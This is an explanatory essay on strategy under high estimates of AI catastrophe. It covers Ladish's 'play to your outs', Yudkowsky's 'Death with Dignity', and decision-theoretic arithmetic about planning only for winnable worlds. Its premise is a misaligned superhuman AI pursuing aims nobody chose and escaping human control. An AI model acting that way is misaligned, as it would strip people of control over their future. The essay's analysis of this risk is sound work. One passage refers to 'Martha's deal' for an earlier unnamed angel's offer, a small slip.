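# Playing to one's outs: planning for the worlds where an AI catastrophe can still be avoided

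## What does "playing to your outs" mean, and how did a card players' rule enter the debate on AI risk?

Playing to one's outs is a rule for someone who is losing a card game. An out is a card or an event, not under the player's full control, that would make a win possible from a losing position. The player identifies their outs and makes the move that does best if one of them turns up, because without an out they lose whatever they do. In April 2022, Jeffrey Ladish applied the rule to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He wrote for people who think AI will very likely destroy humanity and still have to decide what to work on.

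### The rule at the card table

The rule comes from players of Magic: The Gathering, a game in which two players each bring their own deck, draw a card every turn, and use creatures and spells to reduce the other's life total to zero. Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, explained the rule to newer players in 2015 with a semifinal from Pro Tour Honolulu, a tournament held on 3–5 March 2006 (MTG Wiki, *2006 Pro Tour Season*). Craig Jones of England was losing the fifth game to Olivier Ruel of France. Ruel had seven life and Jones had six. Jones had one creature, which could not get past Ruel's. His only card in hand was Char, a spell that deals four damage to a creature or a player and two to whoever casts it. Ruel attacked with two creatures that could deal three damage in total.

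Jones could use Char to kill the stronger attacker, Hand of Cruelty. He would then lose one life to the other creature and two to his own spell, leaving him at three. Or he could let both attackers through, fall to three, and fire Char at Ruel, which would take Ruel from seven to three and Jones himself to one. The commentator Mike Flores argued for killing the creature. Jones saw no real choice, and Snyder's *Char To The Face* quotes his opinion that killing it "merely delays Olivier's victory for a turn". He fired at Ruel, which left him one draw to find his single out, Lightning Helix, a spell that deals exactly the three damage he still needed. He drew it and went on to the final, where he came second. Snyder estimates that the card was worth $16,000 to him.

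Davis writes in *Playing From Behind* that the draw fails more than 90% of the time, but he thinks the play was clearly right. Killing the creature, which looks safer, would have needed more luck. Jones would have had to draw at least one more damage spell just to survive the next turn or two, then a creature worth attacking with, while Ruel drew nothing useful turn after turn. Davis tells players in this position to ask what needs to happen for them to win and to plan everything else around the answer. He also admits that nobody would have noticed the game if the draw had failed. The story therefore illustrates the rule well but is poor evidence of how often it works, so the case for the rule has to rest on the reasoning.

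The Wizards of the Coast column explains that reasoning with an imaginary game. A player is losing, and the only card that can save them is End Hostilities, which destroys every creature on the table. To prepare for it, the player makes two moves that look odd at the time, keeping one creature in hand, where the spell cannot affect it, and sacrificing another as a blocker to protect their life total. The player may or may not prepare for the card, and may or may not draw it, so there are four possible paths.

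| | End Hostilities does not come | End Hostilities comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Play normally** | Loss | The creatures are gone on both sides, but the player is low on life and at a disadvantage. Probable loss |
| **Play as though the card is coming** | Loss | The creatures are gone on both sides, and the player has more life and a spare creature. Probable win |

If the card stays in the deck, the player loses either way and has given up nothing by preparing. If the player draws it, the preparation turns a probable loss into a probable win. The choice doesn't depend on how likely the card is, so a player with one copy left in the deck should prepare just as a player with four copies should, provided that the card is the only way to win.

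The argument depends on that proviso. If normal play sometimes won without End Hostilities, the top left cell would no longer be a certain loss. Sacrificing the blocker would then do real harm, which the player would have to weigh against the chance of drawing the card. The column acknowledges that a single route to victory is rare. A player with several outs has to ask how likely each one is and how to keep as many open as possible. A player who cannot see any should complicate the game, for instance by keeping more creatures on the table, to leave room for something unforeseen. An out can also be an opponent's mistake, such as blocking badly or holding back out of needless caution.

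Some positions have no outs. Handy, in *Winning Games You've Lost*, gives an example in which the deck holds only land, which pays for spells, and copies of Lava Spike, which deals three damage. The opponent has eight life and will win in two turns. Two Lava Spikes deal six damage, so even the best draws would win a turn too late, and Handy advises conceding to save time for the next game. Her general method is to imagine the perfect series of draws and see whether it wins. If it does, the player should do whatever makes that series most likely. Wizards of the Coast's columnist, however, tells players to carry on until their life total is zero, since they may have an out they had not thought of. Both pieces of advice make sense for cards, because a Magic player knows every card in the deck and can sometimes prove that none of them helps, but most positions are too complicated for a proof.

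### What the pessimists expect

In the debate on AI risk, the losing position starts with the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the leading AI companies want to build AI that can do anything a human can do. MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers have made some of the gloomiest forecasts in the field. Its pessimists believe that nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, and that the companies are on course to build one anyway. Such a system could pursue aims that nobody chose for it, and people would be unable to stop it.

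The catastrophe they have in mind is that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its power over its own future. A person's estimate of the chance of this is nicknamed P(doom), though definitions vary. Herman Cappelen and colleagues, in the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026), define it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Also counting futures in which people survive but have no say in what happens gives a figure at least as high, and perhaps much higher.

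These estimates were mostly a specialist matter until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and published his reasons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted him for a general audience: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Many readers learned that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher".

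The people this reference calls pessimists, who think the catastrophe more likely than not, are at the upper end. One of them, who researches "gradual disempowerment" (the idea that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover), wrote for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) in January that such an outcome was not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". The same essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares put their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title expresses near-certainty about what happens if somebody builds the system but leaves open whether anybody will, so it is not by itself an estimate of P(doom).

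Other forecasters are far less worried. Contributors to Scientific American report that forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 often fall between 0 and 10%, and they doubt that such figures are very useful for policy. Their doubt is reasonable, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases, and the published figures do not all describe the same event or period.

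Even a rough estimate of the risk matters, though, because two people who both take the danger seriously can need opposite advice. The card players' rule is for somebody who is behind. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks humanity is ahead, and a player who is ahead should work out which cards could still beat them and give up some of their lead to guard against those cards.

### From "death with dignity" to outs

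Yudkowsky had no doubt that humanity was behind. On 1 April 2022 he published a mock-official post announcing that MIRI had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He thought the chance of survival was so small that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". Few people can keep working for a gain that small, so he proposed that they stop trying to feel motivated by survival and aim instead to help humanity die with a little more dignity.

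He had something fairly exact in mind. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer's speech about hope at very long odds, quotes some of his examples. Humanity dies with more dignity if somebody warns the managers of the fatal AI project and they go ahead anyway than if people tried to produce such a warning and ran out of time, and with less dignity still if nobody tried. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and their base-2 logarithm is expressed in bits, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 50% chance of survival to 67% adds one bit. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% also adds almost exactly one bit, so a project that looks worthless in percentage points can still look worthwhile on this scale.

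On this definition, dignity is the probability of survival on a different scale, so whatever raises one raises the other. Yudkowsky expected readers to ask whether enough dignity would add up to survival. He agreed that it would, but told them not to get their hopes up. The name was also meant to keep people from planning around convenient assumptions.

The date left some readers, including Speyer, unsure how much of this Yudkowsky meant. Ladish thought Yudkowsky meant nearly all of it, because he had heard him say much the same on other days of the year. In his reply later that month, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival. He objected only to the name "dying with dignity", which he found demotivating and depressing. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about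 terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and the words suggested to him a person who has accepted death and stopped fighting it.

The alternative came out of a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, in which Rose brought up the card game Magic. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards would give a chance of winning if the player drew them or the opponent failed to, and to plan for one of those cases even if it is unlikely. Limiting the damage and picking up small gains is tempting but nearly always fails. Ladish thought this described the strategy Yudkowsky was already recommending, under a name that suggested someone careful and engaged rather than resigned. A player can follow it while knowing that most continuations lose. Ladish wanted to keep hope as a motive, and thought a person could do so while being realistic about the odds.

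He noted that the comparison is imperfect because nobody has a list of the cards that could save humanity, so one cannot wait for a particular draw. Playing to one's outs might therefore mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He suggested searching for alignment methods that might work, for exceptionally talented people who could do the research, and for policies that would allow more time and ease the race between developers. He also thought that any successful plan would need several things to go right at once, and that a person could reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others would happen. He added that the phrase does not justify reckless schemes.

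Ladish called the two strategies identical, but some commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* were not convinced. One argued that dignity is appealing because it is easier to see. When two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, you may still be able to tell which is saner and more careful, but asking which has an out gives no answer. Another objected that if the advice comes down to learning more about the position, talk of outs adds nothing. A commenter who defended the phrase conceded that they knew of no outs at the time and were working on things that an out might require.

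These objections have some force. People who have found an out will act much the same under either name, but for those who haven't, Yudkowsky's gives a standard for today's work, while Ladish's is an instruction to keep searching. Ladish's main defence was practical. He thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and he said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had sapped their motivation. That is one person's report, and Ladish did not claim to know how large the effect was. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was the wrong frame for him, somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" suited people like him, and not very confident that it should replace the other name for everybody.

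People still link to his post four years later. Four posts and three comments from 2025 and 2026 do so on LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. One of the posts, from July 2025, reviews what transformative AI would mean for animal welfare. Another, from August 2026, discusses whether human-level AI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction, to help.

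## When is it rational to plan only for the worlds you can still save?

The player in Wizards of the Coast's imaginary game had one way to win, so they could choose by comparing the four paths, without estimating any probabilities. Someone planning for AI risk can rarely do that, because there may be several ways to avoid the catastrophe, and a plan that helps with one may get in the way of another. It can still be right to ignore the hopeless cases, but working out when takes a little arithmetic.

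### Why lost worlds drop out of the sum

A planner can start by dividing up the ways things might be and calling each of them a world. In one world alignment turns out to be easy, in another it turns out to be impossible in the time available, and so on. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of world *i*, and *s*ᵢ(A) for the chance that humanity survives in that world if the planner carries out plan A. Write *s*ᵢ(0) for the chance if the planner does nothing new. The plan then changes the total chance of survival by

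Σ *p*ᵢ × [*s*ᵢ(A) − *s*ᵢ(0)]

Each world adds its probability times the plan's effect on the chance of survival there. That chance is zero in a lost world and one in a safe world, with or without the plan, so neither adds anything. Only winnable worlds, where human effort can still change the result, do. A planner who compares plans by their effect on survival can ignore the other worlds and get the same ranking.

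The statistician Leonard Savage defended a general principle of this kind in 1954, the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote his illustration. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy, even though he doesn't know who will win.

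Savage thought the principle too loose to serve as an axiom, so he replaced it with more exact ones. The one that bears on lost worlds is his postulate P2. Take any event E, and let *f*E*h* stand for an act that has the results of *f* if E happens and the results of *h* if it doesn't. With ≽ meaning "is at least as good as", the postulate is

*f*E*h* ≽ *g*E*h* if and only if *f*E*h*′ ≽ *g*E*h*′

If two plans have the same results in some worlds, the choice between them cannot depend on what those results are. No plan affects survival in worlds that cannot be saved, so the planner could imagine that all of those worlds were safe and the ranking of the plans would stay the same.

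Economists and philosophers argue about P2. Baccelli and Hartmann note a common view that it is the most contentious of the supposed requirements of rational choice under uncertainty, and most rivals to standard expected utility theory weaken it. A pessimist can avoid much of this dispute. If survival is all that counts and the probabilities are definite numbers, anyone who prefers a higher chance of survival to a lower one will rank plans by the sum above. But the probabilities for AI are very vague, which brings the dispute back.

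The planner also has to describe the worlds so that the plan doesn't change their probabilities. The businessman's purchase won't change who becomes president, but a campaign for a halt (an enforced national or international stop to the development of more capable AI) might well make governments more willing to agree to one. "Governments would agree to a halt if enough people made the case" is therefore a better description of a world than "governments agree to a halt", because the campaign affects what happens in that world but not whether it is the real one.

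### Two plans in three worlds

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on which worlds the planner leaves out. The planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the world is lost, a 5% chance that alignment is easy, and a 15% chance that alignment is hard but a halt is reachable. Plan X might be a research programme that helps only if alignment is easy. Its upbeat publicity also makes governments a little less willing to stop. Plan Y might prepare for a halt.

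| World | Probability | Survival now | Survival with Plan X | Survival with Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alignment proves easy | 5% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| A halt is reachable | 15% | 30% | 25% | 36% |
| **Total chance of survival** | | **6.5%** | **6.75%** | **7.4%** |

Plan X gains 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point from the case where alignment is easy. It loses 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points from the case where a halt is reachable, for a net gain of 0.25 points. Plan Y gains 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points, which is 3.6 times Plan X's net gain.

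Suppose the planner now conditions on the world being winnable, reasoning as though that were true, whatever its probability. This removes the lost world and keeps the other two in proportion, so easy alignment gets 25% and a reachable halt gets 75%. Plan X gains 1.25 points and Plan Y gains 4.5. Both figures are five times larger than before, so Plan Y is still 3.6 times as good.

Conditioning on easy alignment makes Plan X look clearly better, because in that world it raises survival by 20 points and Plan Y does nothing. This calculation leaves out the world where a halt matters, so it misses the damage Plan X does to the prospects of a halt. If that damage were more than about 6.7 points (1 ÷ 0.15) instead of 5, Plan X would lower the total chance of survival, yet a planner who considered only easy alignment would rate it just as highly. Savage's postulate doesn't justify dropping the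 world where a halt matters, because the two plans have different results there.

The ranking is also sensitive to probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the lost world stays at 80% and only the split between the other two changes, Plan X gains nothing overall when easy alignment has a probability of 4%. It matches Plan Y at about 7.1% and is the better plan above that. A planner who cannot tell 4% from 8% therefore cannot tell whether Plan X is worthless or the best plan.

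### What the card rule takes for granted

The card rule avoids these difficulties because the game meets four conditions. The player knows the outs, preparing for one does no harm if the card doesn't come, only winning matters, and the player can learn nothing more before moving. Each condition holds only loosely, at best, for AI.

Ladish admitted that nobody has a list of humanity's outs, but Joe Collman, commenting on his post, thought the warning needed far more emphasis. Collman cautioned that a supposed out may not be one, and that the outs people have thought of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of will feel that they are playing to their outs, while perhaps ruining others they never noticed. He added that people can make this mistake without ever stating the assumption behind it, just by forgetting to ask whether someone else has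 found, or will find, an approach they missed.

In the example, a small mistake about which cases are lost is enough to make Plan X a net loss. Suppose a tenth of the supposedly lost cases, or 8% of the total probability, contain an out that nobody has noticed. If Plan X lowers survival in those cases by 4 points, it loses another 0.32 points overall, which is more than its whole net gain. A commenter who defended the phrase replied that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. That is probably true, but it doesn't address Collman's worry about what other people's mistaken bets do to those outs.

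Another commenter suggested that one of the outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player expects. If so, ordinary careful play will beat almost any gamble that makes sense only in a desperate position. For AI, this would mean that the pessimist has overestimated the danger. Someone who is 90% sure of being far behind still sees a 10% chance that they aren't, and a reckless plan could do most of its harm in that case.

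The card player gave up nothing by preparing for an out, but plans about AI use researchers, money and political goodwill that other plans also need. One commenter on Ladish's post thought that plans which depend on an assumption are very likely to damage the remaining opportunities if the assumption is false, and that the damage is worse when people commit to different plans. The damage will vary between plans. A mathematician who spends five years on an alignment method that fails has used up five years of one person's work, whereas a failed public campaign may make the next one harder for everybody.

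Unlike the player, a planner may not have to act now. Suppose the planner in the example could find out which of the two winnable worlds was real before choosing. They would carry out Plan X if alignment was easy and Plan Y if a halt was reachable, and would gain 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points. Committing to Plan Y now gains 0.9, so finding out first would be slightly better even if the delay halved the effect of both plans. Real evidence would be less conclusive, and the delay could cut the effect by more than half if dangerous AI is close. Still, the calculation supports Ladish's advice that someone without an out should look for one before acting. The advice fails when the search takes so long that neither plan can work any more.

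### Long odds and the price of a plan

In a game of Magic, it doesn't matter how narrowly you win or lose, so it makes sense to give up anything for a slightly better chance of winning. One commenter on Ladish's post pointed out that life may not be like this. A drastic or expensive action might be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but if it improves them by only 0.02%, the other things it damages may matter more. A person who asks only which out is best will take the action in both cases.

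This objection leaves the ranking of plans alone. Make the winnable worlds ten times less likely, so that the world is lost with 98% probability, alignment is easy with 0.5% and a halt is reachable with 1.5%. Plan X now gains 0.025 points and Plan Y gains 0.09, and Plan Y is still 3.6 times as good. Both gains have shrunk, though, while the costs have stayed as they were. If *V* is the value of survival and *C* is the cost to everything else people care about, a plan is worth carrying out only if

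*V* × (gain in the chance of survival) > *C*

Suppose the planner thinks a year of hardship for everybody is worth it only if it raises the chance of survival by at least half a percentage point. Plan Y would then justify the hardship at the original odds but not at the longer ones. The plan improves survival only in the worlds that can still be saved, but people in the lost worlds go through the hardship too.

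Someone could reply that *V* is enormous, since survival includes all the generations who might come afterwards. Even 0.09 points could then justify almost any sacrifice, and the condition that only winning counts would nearly hold. The reply is consistent, but it makes the planner's choice depend on the exact size of a very small number. An error of a tenth of a percentage point could then lead to a great deal of suffering for no gain, though the same error would hardly matter in a choice between two harmless research projects.

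Yudkowsky's log odds rank plans with a known effect just as probability does, but the two can rank gambles differently. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% and a plan is equally likely to raise it to 3% or cut it to 0.1%. The average is 1.55%, so the plan improves the probability. In log odds, the starting point is about −6.6 bits and the two results are about −5.0 and −10.0, which average −7.5, so the gamble is a bad one by this measure.

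If the estimates are right and survival is all that matters, probability is the correct guide, because a 1.55% chance is better than a 1% chance. A commenter on Ladish's post suggested that Yudkowsky would still object because he doesn't trust people to think sanely about plans that lose in log odds but promise a higher probability of success if some assumption holds. He would expect such plans to do far worse than their planners think, even when the assumption does hold. Averaging log odds would then be a crude protection against overconfidence, since it penalises any plan that might destroy most of the remaining chance.

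### Wagers in ethics

The philosopher Jacob Ross makes a similar argument about ethics in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006). He considers people who suspect that nihilism is true, meaning that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If it is true, they have no reason to prefer any act to another. Nihilism therefore gives them no reason to act against what other ethical theories recommend, so for practical purposes they may assume it is false.

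Other versions of the wager replace nihilism's alternative with something more specific. One of them starts from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks. In Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, an essay critical of this version, the value of an act is

*P* × (value if moral realism is true) + (1 − *P*) × 0

where *P* is the probability of moral realism. The zero does the same work as the zero for a lost world. The essay also mentions that Yudkowsky held a version of the argument in 1997, in connection with superintelligence.

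In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), William MacAskill objected that the principle behind Ross's argument can make a person's preferences circular. Someone might take seriously three ethical theories that each compare only one pair of options. One ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and the third ranks C above A. If an unopposed reason settles each choice, this person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so whatever they pick, they should have picked something else.

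Planning by the chance of survival avoids this objection. Lost worlds still count in the comparison, but every plan scores zero in them, and ranking plans by a single number cannot produce a circle.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more troublesome objection. He considers people who think that almost nothing matters unless a strong form of moral realism is true, one with moral facts that can't be reduced to natural facts. They find this view improbable but propose to act as though it were true. Carlsmith imagines that an angel who knows whether the view is true offers them a deal. She will pay them a hundred dollars if it is true, and burn them, their families and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Someone who gives the view a 1% chance would be accepting a 99% chance of these deaths for an average gain of one dollar. Anyone who ignores every world in which the view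 is false should take the deal, and Carlsmith sees this as a reason not to act as though the view were true.

He argues that people who would take the deal have made one of two mistakes. They may have been too sure that nothing matters if their preferred theory is false, since even a small chance that the children's lives matter anyway makes the deal terrible. Or they may have forgotten that they would still care about the children even if nihilism were true. He advises people to work out which bets their stated views imply and then ask whether they would really take them.

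A pessimist about AI can make both mistakes. The lost worlds may not be completely lost, and a plan that ignores them may destroy a small chance of survival in the worlds the pessimist thinks most likely. The people in a lost world also still have some years to live, and those years can go well or badly. A plan that ruined those years to raise the chance of survival elsewhere by a hundredth of a percentage point would resemble Martha's deal, although it would look harmless to anyone who counted only winnable worlds. The original argument for ignoring lost worlds is correct about survival, but it fails when a plan does other harm.

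### Accepting something without believing it

Even where leaving out the lost worlds is harmless, a planner who does so is acting on an assumption they think is probably false. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, offers an account of how a sensible person can do this. He argues that people often take a proposition for granted in one piece of practical reasoning when they would not take it for granted elsewhere. He calls this acceptance, and distinguishes it from belief and from mere supposition or pretence.

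*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from belief in four ways. People can accept something for one purpose and not for another, while a belief doesn't vary with the context. Belief aims at truth, but practical considerations that are no evidence for a proposition can be good reasons to accept it. People can decide what to accept, but normally not what to believe. And someone's beliefs should fit together into a single picture, whereas what they accept in different contexts need not.

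In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a construction project gets a range of likely prices from each subcontractor and accepts that every cost will be at the top of its range. They don't believe this, and they would be unwise to bet on it, but accepting it is a sensible way to make sure the money doesn't run out. A defence lawyer may likewise accept that a client is innocent while believing the client is guilty. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, adds that the lawyer may accept this in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends. She emphasises that accepting a proposition implies no particular confidence that it is true. On her account, the person leaves their belief unchanged but stops it from having its usual effects on their reasoning.

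A pessimist can likewise choose research projects on the assumption that the world is winnable and still say that catastrophe is 80% likely. Carlsmith describes Bob, who is 99% sure that he is about to die of poison. Since his choices matter little if he is right, Bob acts as though he will be fine. If he survives, he deserves credit for his reasoning, but not for predicting his survival. Carlsmith also mentions a friend who was drawn to the realist's wager and wondered whether to lower his confidence in evolution, because it is hard to reconcile with moral realism. Doing so would have turned a policy for making decisions into a false belief about biology, which the wager doesn't require.

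Lennertz points out that there are limits to what people can accept. In most situations, nobody can seriously reason and act as though gravity didn't apply to them. He also thinks it irrational to switch back and forth constantly, since nobody can carry out a plan that way. When probabilities are vague, he suggests, people can accept a definite figure in order to reach a decision. Often the choice of figure doesn't affect the decision. Somebody wearing a $3,000 suede coat should take an umbrella whether the chance of rain is 10% or 80%. But for the planner with Plans X and Y, 4% and 8% lead to opposite choices, and accepting one of those figures to get on with the work doesn't make it more accurate.

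Lennertz quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says it can be reasonable to accept something false if doing so simplifies an inquiry and doesn't significantly affect the answer. Assuming that the world can still be saved meets this test when the question is which plan adds most to the chance of survival, because the worlds that can't be saved don't change the answer. It doesn't meet the test when the question is how much hardship a plan can justify or whether to save for old age.

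The test also separates the two kinds of assumption that Ladish distinguished, improbable ones that merely make the situation comfortable and ones that have to hold if humanity is to avoid extinction. When comparing plans for their effect on survival, a planner can safely assume a condition that has to hold in every winnable world, because this excludes only cases where the choice of plan makes no difference. "Alignment is easy" is not such a condition in the example, because humanity could also survive through a halt, and assuming it changes the answer from Plan Y to Plan X.

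## What is wrong with assuming whatever would make the problem solvable?

A planner who assumes that alignment is easy, because the plan would otherwise fail, is doing what Yudkowsky warned against in "Death with Dignity". In that post's second question, an imagined reader has a clever scheme for saving the world that others have argued almost certainly cannot work. The reader wants to act as though it will work, because everybody dies anyway if the arguments are right. When Yudkowsky objects, the reader restates the idea in terms of expected utility, arguing that if all the hope lies in worlds where the scheme works, only those worlds count.

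Yudkowsky calls an assumption of this kind a comfortable improbability, an unlikely assumption that someone adopts because it makes the situation feel manageable. He makes four claims against it:

- The worlds that survive are ones where people kept an accurate picture of their situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went well.
- People do not stop at one convenient assumption.
- A scheme that seems 40% likely to work in a complicated, untested field has almost no chance.
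- Desperate schemes take resources from better work, and usually do active damage.

He gave no data for any of them, so they have to stand on their reasoning.

### How much of it Yudkowsky meant

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) still describes the April Fools' Day post as "ostensibly" a joke. But soon after the post appeared, a colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because expecting to fail isn't a strategy. In the last answer, Yudkowsky pretends to reassure a reader who hopes the whole post is a joke, but he was serious in his answer about clever schemes.

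The idea was also older than the post. In early September 2021 he held an online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.) One guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he could. He answered that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He said people could hope and prepare for a miracle that broke some part of his model of the situation, meaning a surprise that made the problem easier than he predicted. Such a surprise need not be extremely unlikely. Preparing for it would probably look like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events he thought most likely.

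### Preparing for a surprise nobody has chosen

Yudkowsky accepts that people are wrong about some things in AI, and that an error might work in humanity's favour. He thinks it much less likely that the error will be exactly the one somebody's scheme requires. Suppose there are twenty possible lucky surprises, each with a probability of 0.5%, and at most one of them will happen. A scheme built for one surprise might raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if that surprise happens, which adds 0.1 points overall. General preparation might add only 3 points, but it would do so whichever surprise happens, which adds 0.3 points overall. General preparation loses this advantage if it adds less than one point in each case. His claim therefore depends on whether people can do anything useful before they know what the surprise will be.

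In 2021 he thought general preparation was possible. A team that had a lucky break in alignment would still need time to use it, and he expected rivals to be between three months and two years behind. The team would also have to keep its earlier work secret, because if a company stopped publishing only in the last months, almost all the prerequisites for a dangerous system would already be public. He wanted companies to set up small closed groups of trustworthy researchers and to let unpublished results count toward promotion. If 150 employees knew an idea, he expected it to leak. These measures would help with many different breakthroughs in alignment but much less with a political surprise, so even this general preparation assumes that the surprise will come from alignment research.

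One commenter on Ladish's post compared the approach to tidying up code when you don't know where the bugs are. That is sensible advice, but nobody can check whether people in the worlds that survive followed it. Success stories are little help, because we seldom hear from people whose long shots failed.

The claim also leaves room for work on long shots. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky praised the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for trying to have foundational ideas. He thought all the ideas were wrong, but said that with ten more people like Christiano something might go right. He thought most other work avoided the hard problem, because researchers like projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper. A researcher can therefore spend years on an idea that will probably fail without making the mistake Yudkowsky describes, which is believing that the idea will work because nothing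 else would.

### How one assumption becomes three

Someone with a scheme for avoiding catastrophe can dismiss any unwelcome fact by saying that if it is true, we are doomed, so we may as well assume it isn't. The reply works equally well against the next fact, and it provides no rule for when to stop. Yudkowsky adds that people who reason this way usually don't notice how often they do it.

Suppose each assumption has a probability of 0.3, the assumptions are independent, and the scheme raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points if they all hold.

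| Assumptions made | Probability that all of them hold | What the 10 points are worth overall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 | 3 points |
| Two | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| Three | 0.027 | 0.27 points |

Suppose the reader has been ignoring a world with a probability of 0.10, in which a duller plan would raise the chance of survival by 5 points. That plan is worth 0.5 points, which is less than the scheme is worth after one or two assumptions but nearly twice what it is worth after three. A reader who considers only the assumed world will miss this, because there the scheme gains 10 points and the duller plan gains nothing.

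Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, people could use it only once. This is a useful warning but a crude rule, because the combined probability of the assumptions matters more than their number. A planner who makes one assumption with a probability of 0.02 is worse off than one who makes three independent assumptions with a probability of 0.3 each, since those three have a combined probability of 0.027.

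Assumptions are rarely independent, either. A planner might assume that governments come to fear AI, that they then sign a treaty, and that they enforce it. If the first has a probability of 0.3, and each of the others has a probability of 0.6 given those before it, all three have a joint probability of 0.108. The 10 points are then worth 1.08 overall, and the scheme beats the duller plan again. Other combinations are worse than the table suggests. For example, a planner might assume both that AI will progress slowly and that it will soon be good enough to solve alignment for us, though each makes the other less likely.

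Yudkowsky's only evidence that people add assumptions in this way is his impression of the people he has argued with. Trials in which people planned solutions to puzzle games give more direct evidence on the question.

### Things that must go right in any success

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Ladish separated comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right in any success, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose humanity survives only in worlds where all three assumptions hold. The example's ignored world, where survival is possible without one of them, then cannot exist. No plan makes any difference outside the 2.7%. A plan that gains 10 points inside the 2.7% adds 0.27 points overall, and one that gains 6 adds about 0.16. The plans rank the same overall as they do inside the assumed world, so stacking the assumptions doesn't make the choice worse.

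It also becomes easier to see what work on a single condition achieves. If all three conditions have a probability of 0.3, raising one to 0.4 increases the chance that all three hold from 2.7% to 3.6%. If one condition starts at 0.1 instead, raising it to 0.2 doubles that chance. So the least likely condition, which someone who wanted comfort would avoid, can be the best one to work on, provided that ten percentage points are as easy to gain there as elsewhere.

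The test is whether humanity could still survive by some other route if the assumption were false. People who have run out of ideas will find it easy to conclude that there is no other route. Collman's warning about unnoticed outs applies most to them.

One commenter thought Ladish's advice against comfortable improbabilities was too vague to reassure anyone. Ladish replied that he had pointed to Yudkowsky's warning. He thought this was enough because he saw more people failing to look for good plans than making dangerous ones. Neither gave figures. Even if Ladish was right about which mistake is more common, the phrase "playing to one's outs" still needs the test that goes with it.

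### Can a 40% chance really be no chance?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that estimates of whether a scheme will work should be heavily discounted. If even he thinks a scheme should definitely work in theory, he gives it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If it seems to have a 40% chance in a complicated, untested field, he gives it 0%. He expects alignment to be harder than rocketry or computer security because nobody has done it before, the target is small, some of the forces involved work against the designer, and no one can test everything beforehand.

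Whether the two figures are consistent depends on why schemes fail. Suppose every scheme has one hidden requirement that holds half the time. The scheme that looked certain to work then has a 50% chance, and the one that looked 40% likely to work has a 20% chance, which makes it well worth pursuing.

Suppose instead that the field's difficulty is equally strong evidence against every scheme. It then moves every estimate by the same distance on Yudkowsky's log-odds scale. If "definitely" means 99%, evidence that lowers it to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the 40% scheme's odds by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%, close to his answer. If "definitely" means 95%, the result is 3.4%.

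The estimates of 20% and 0.7% differ by a factor of about thirty, so the claim needs more support than Yudkowsky gives it. It would be true if schemes with visible problems also had more hidden ones. That seems likely, since a designer who can see several weak steps has probably not worked out the rest. But nobody has a record of comparable schemes that could be used to estimate the size of the effect.

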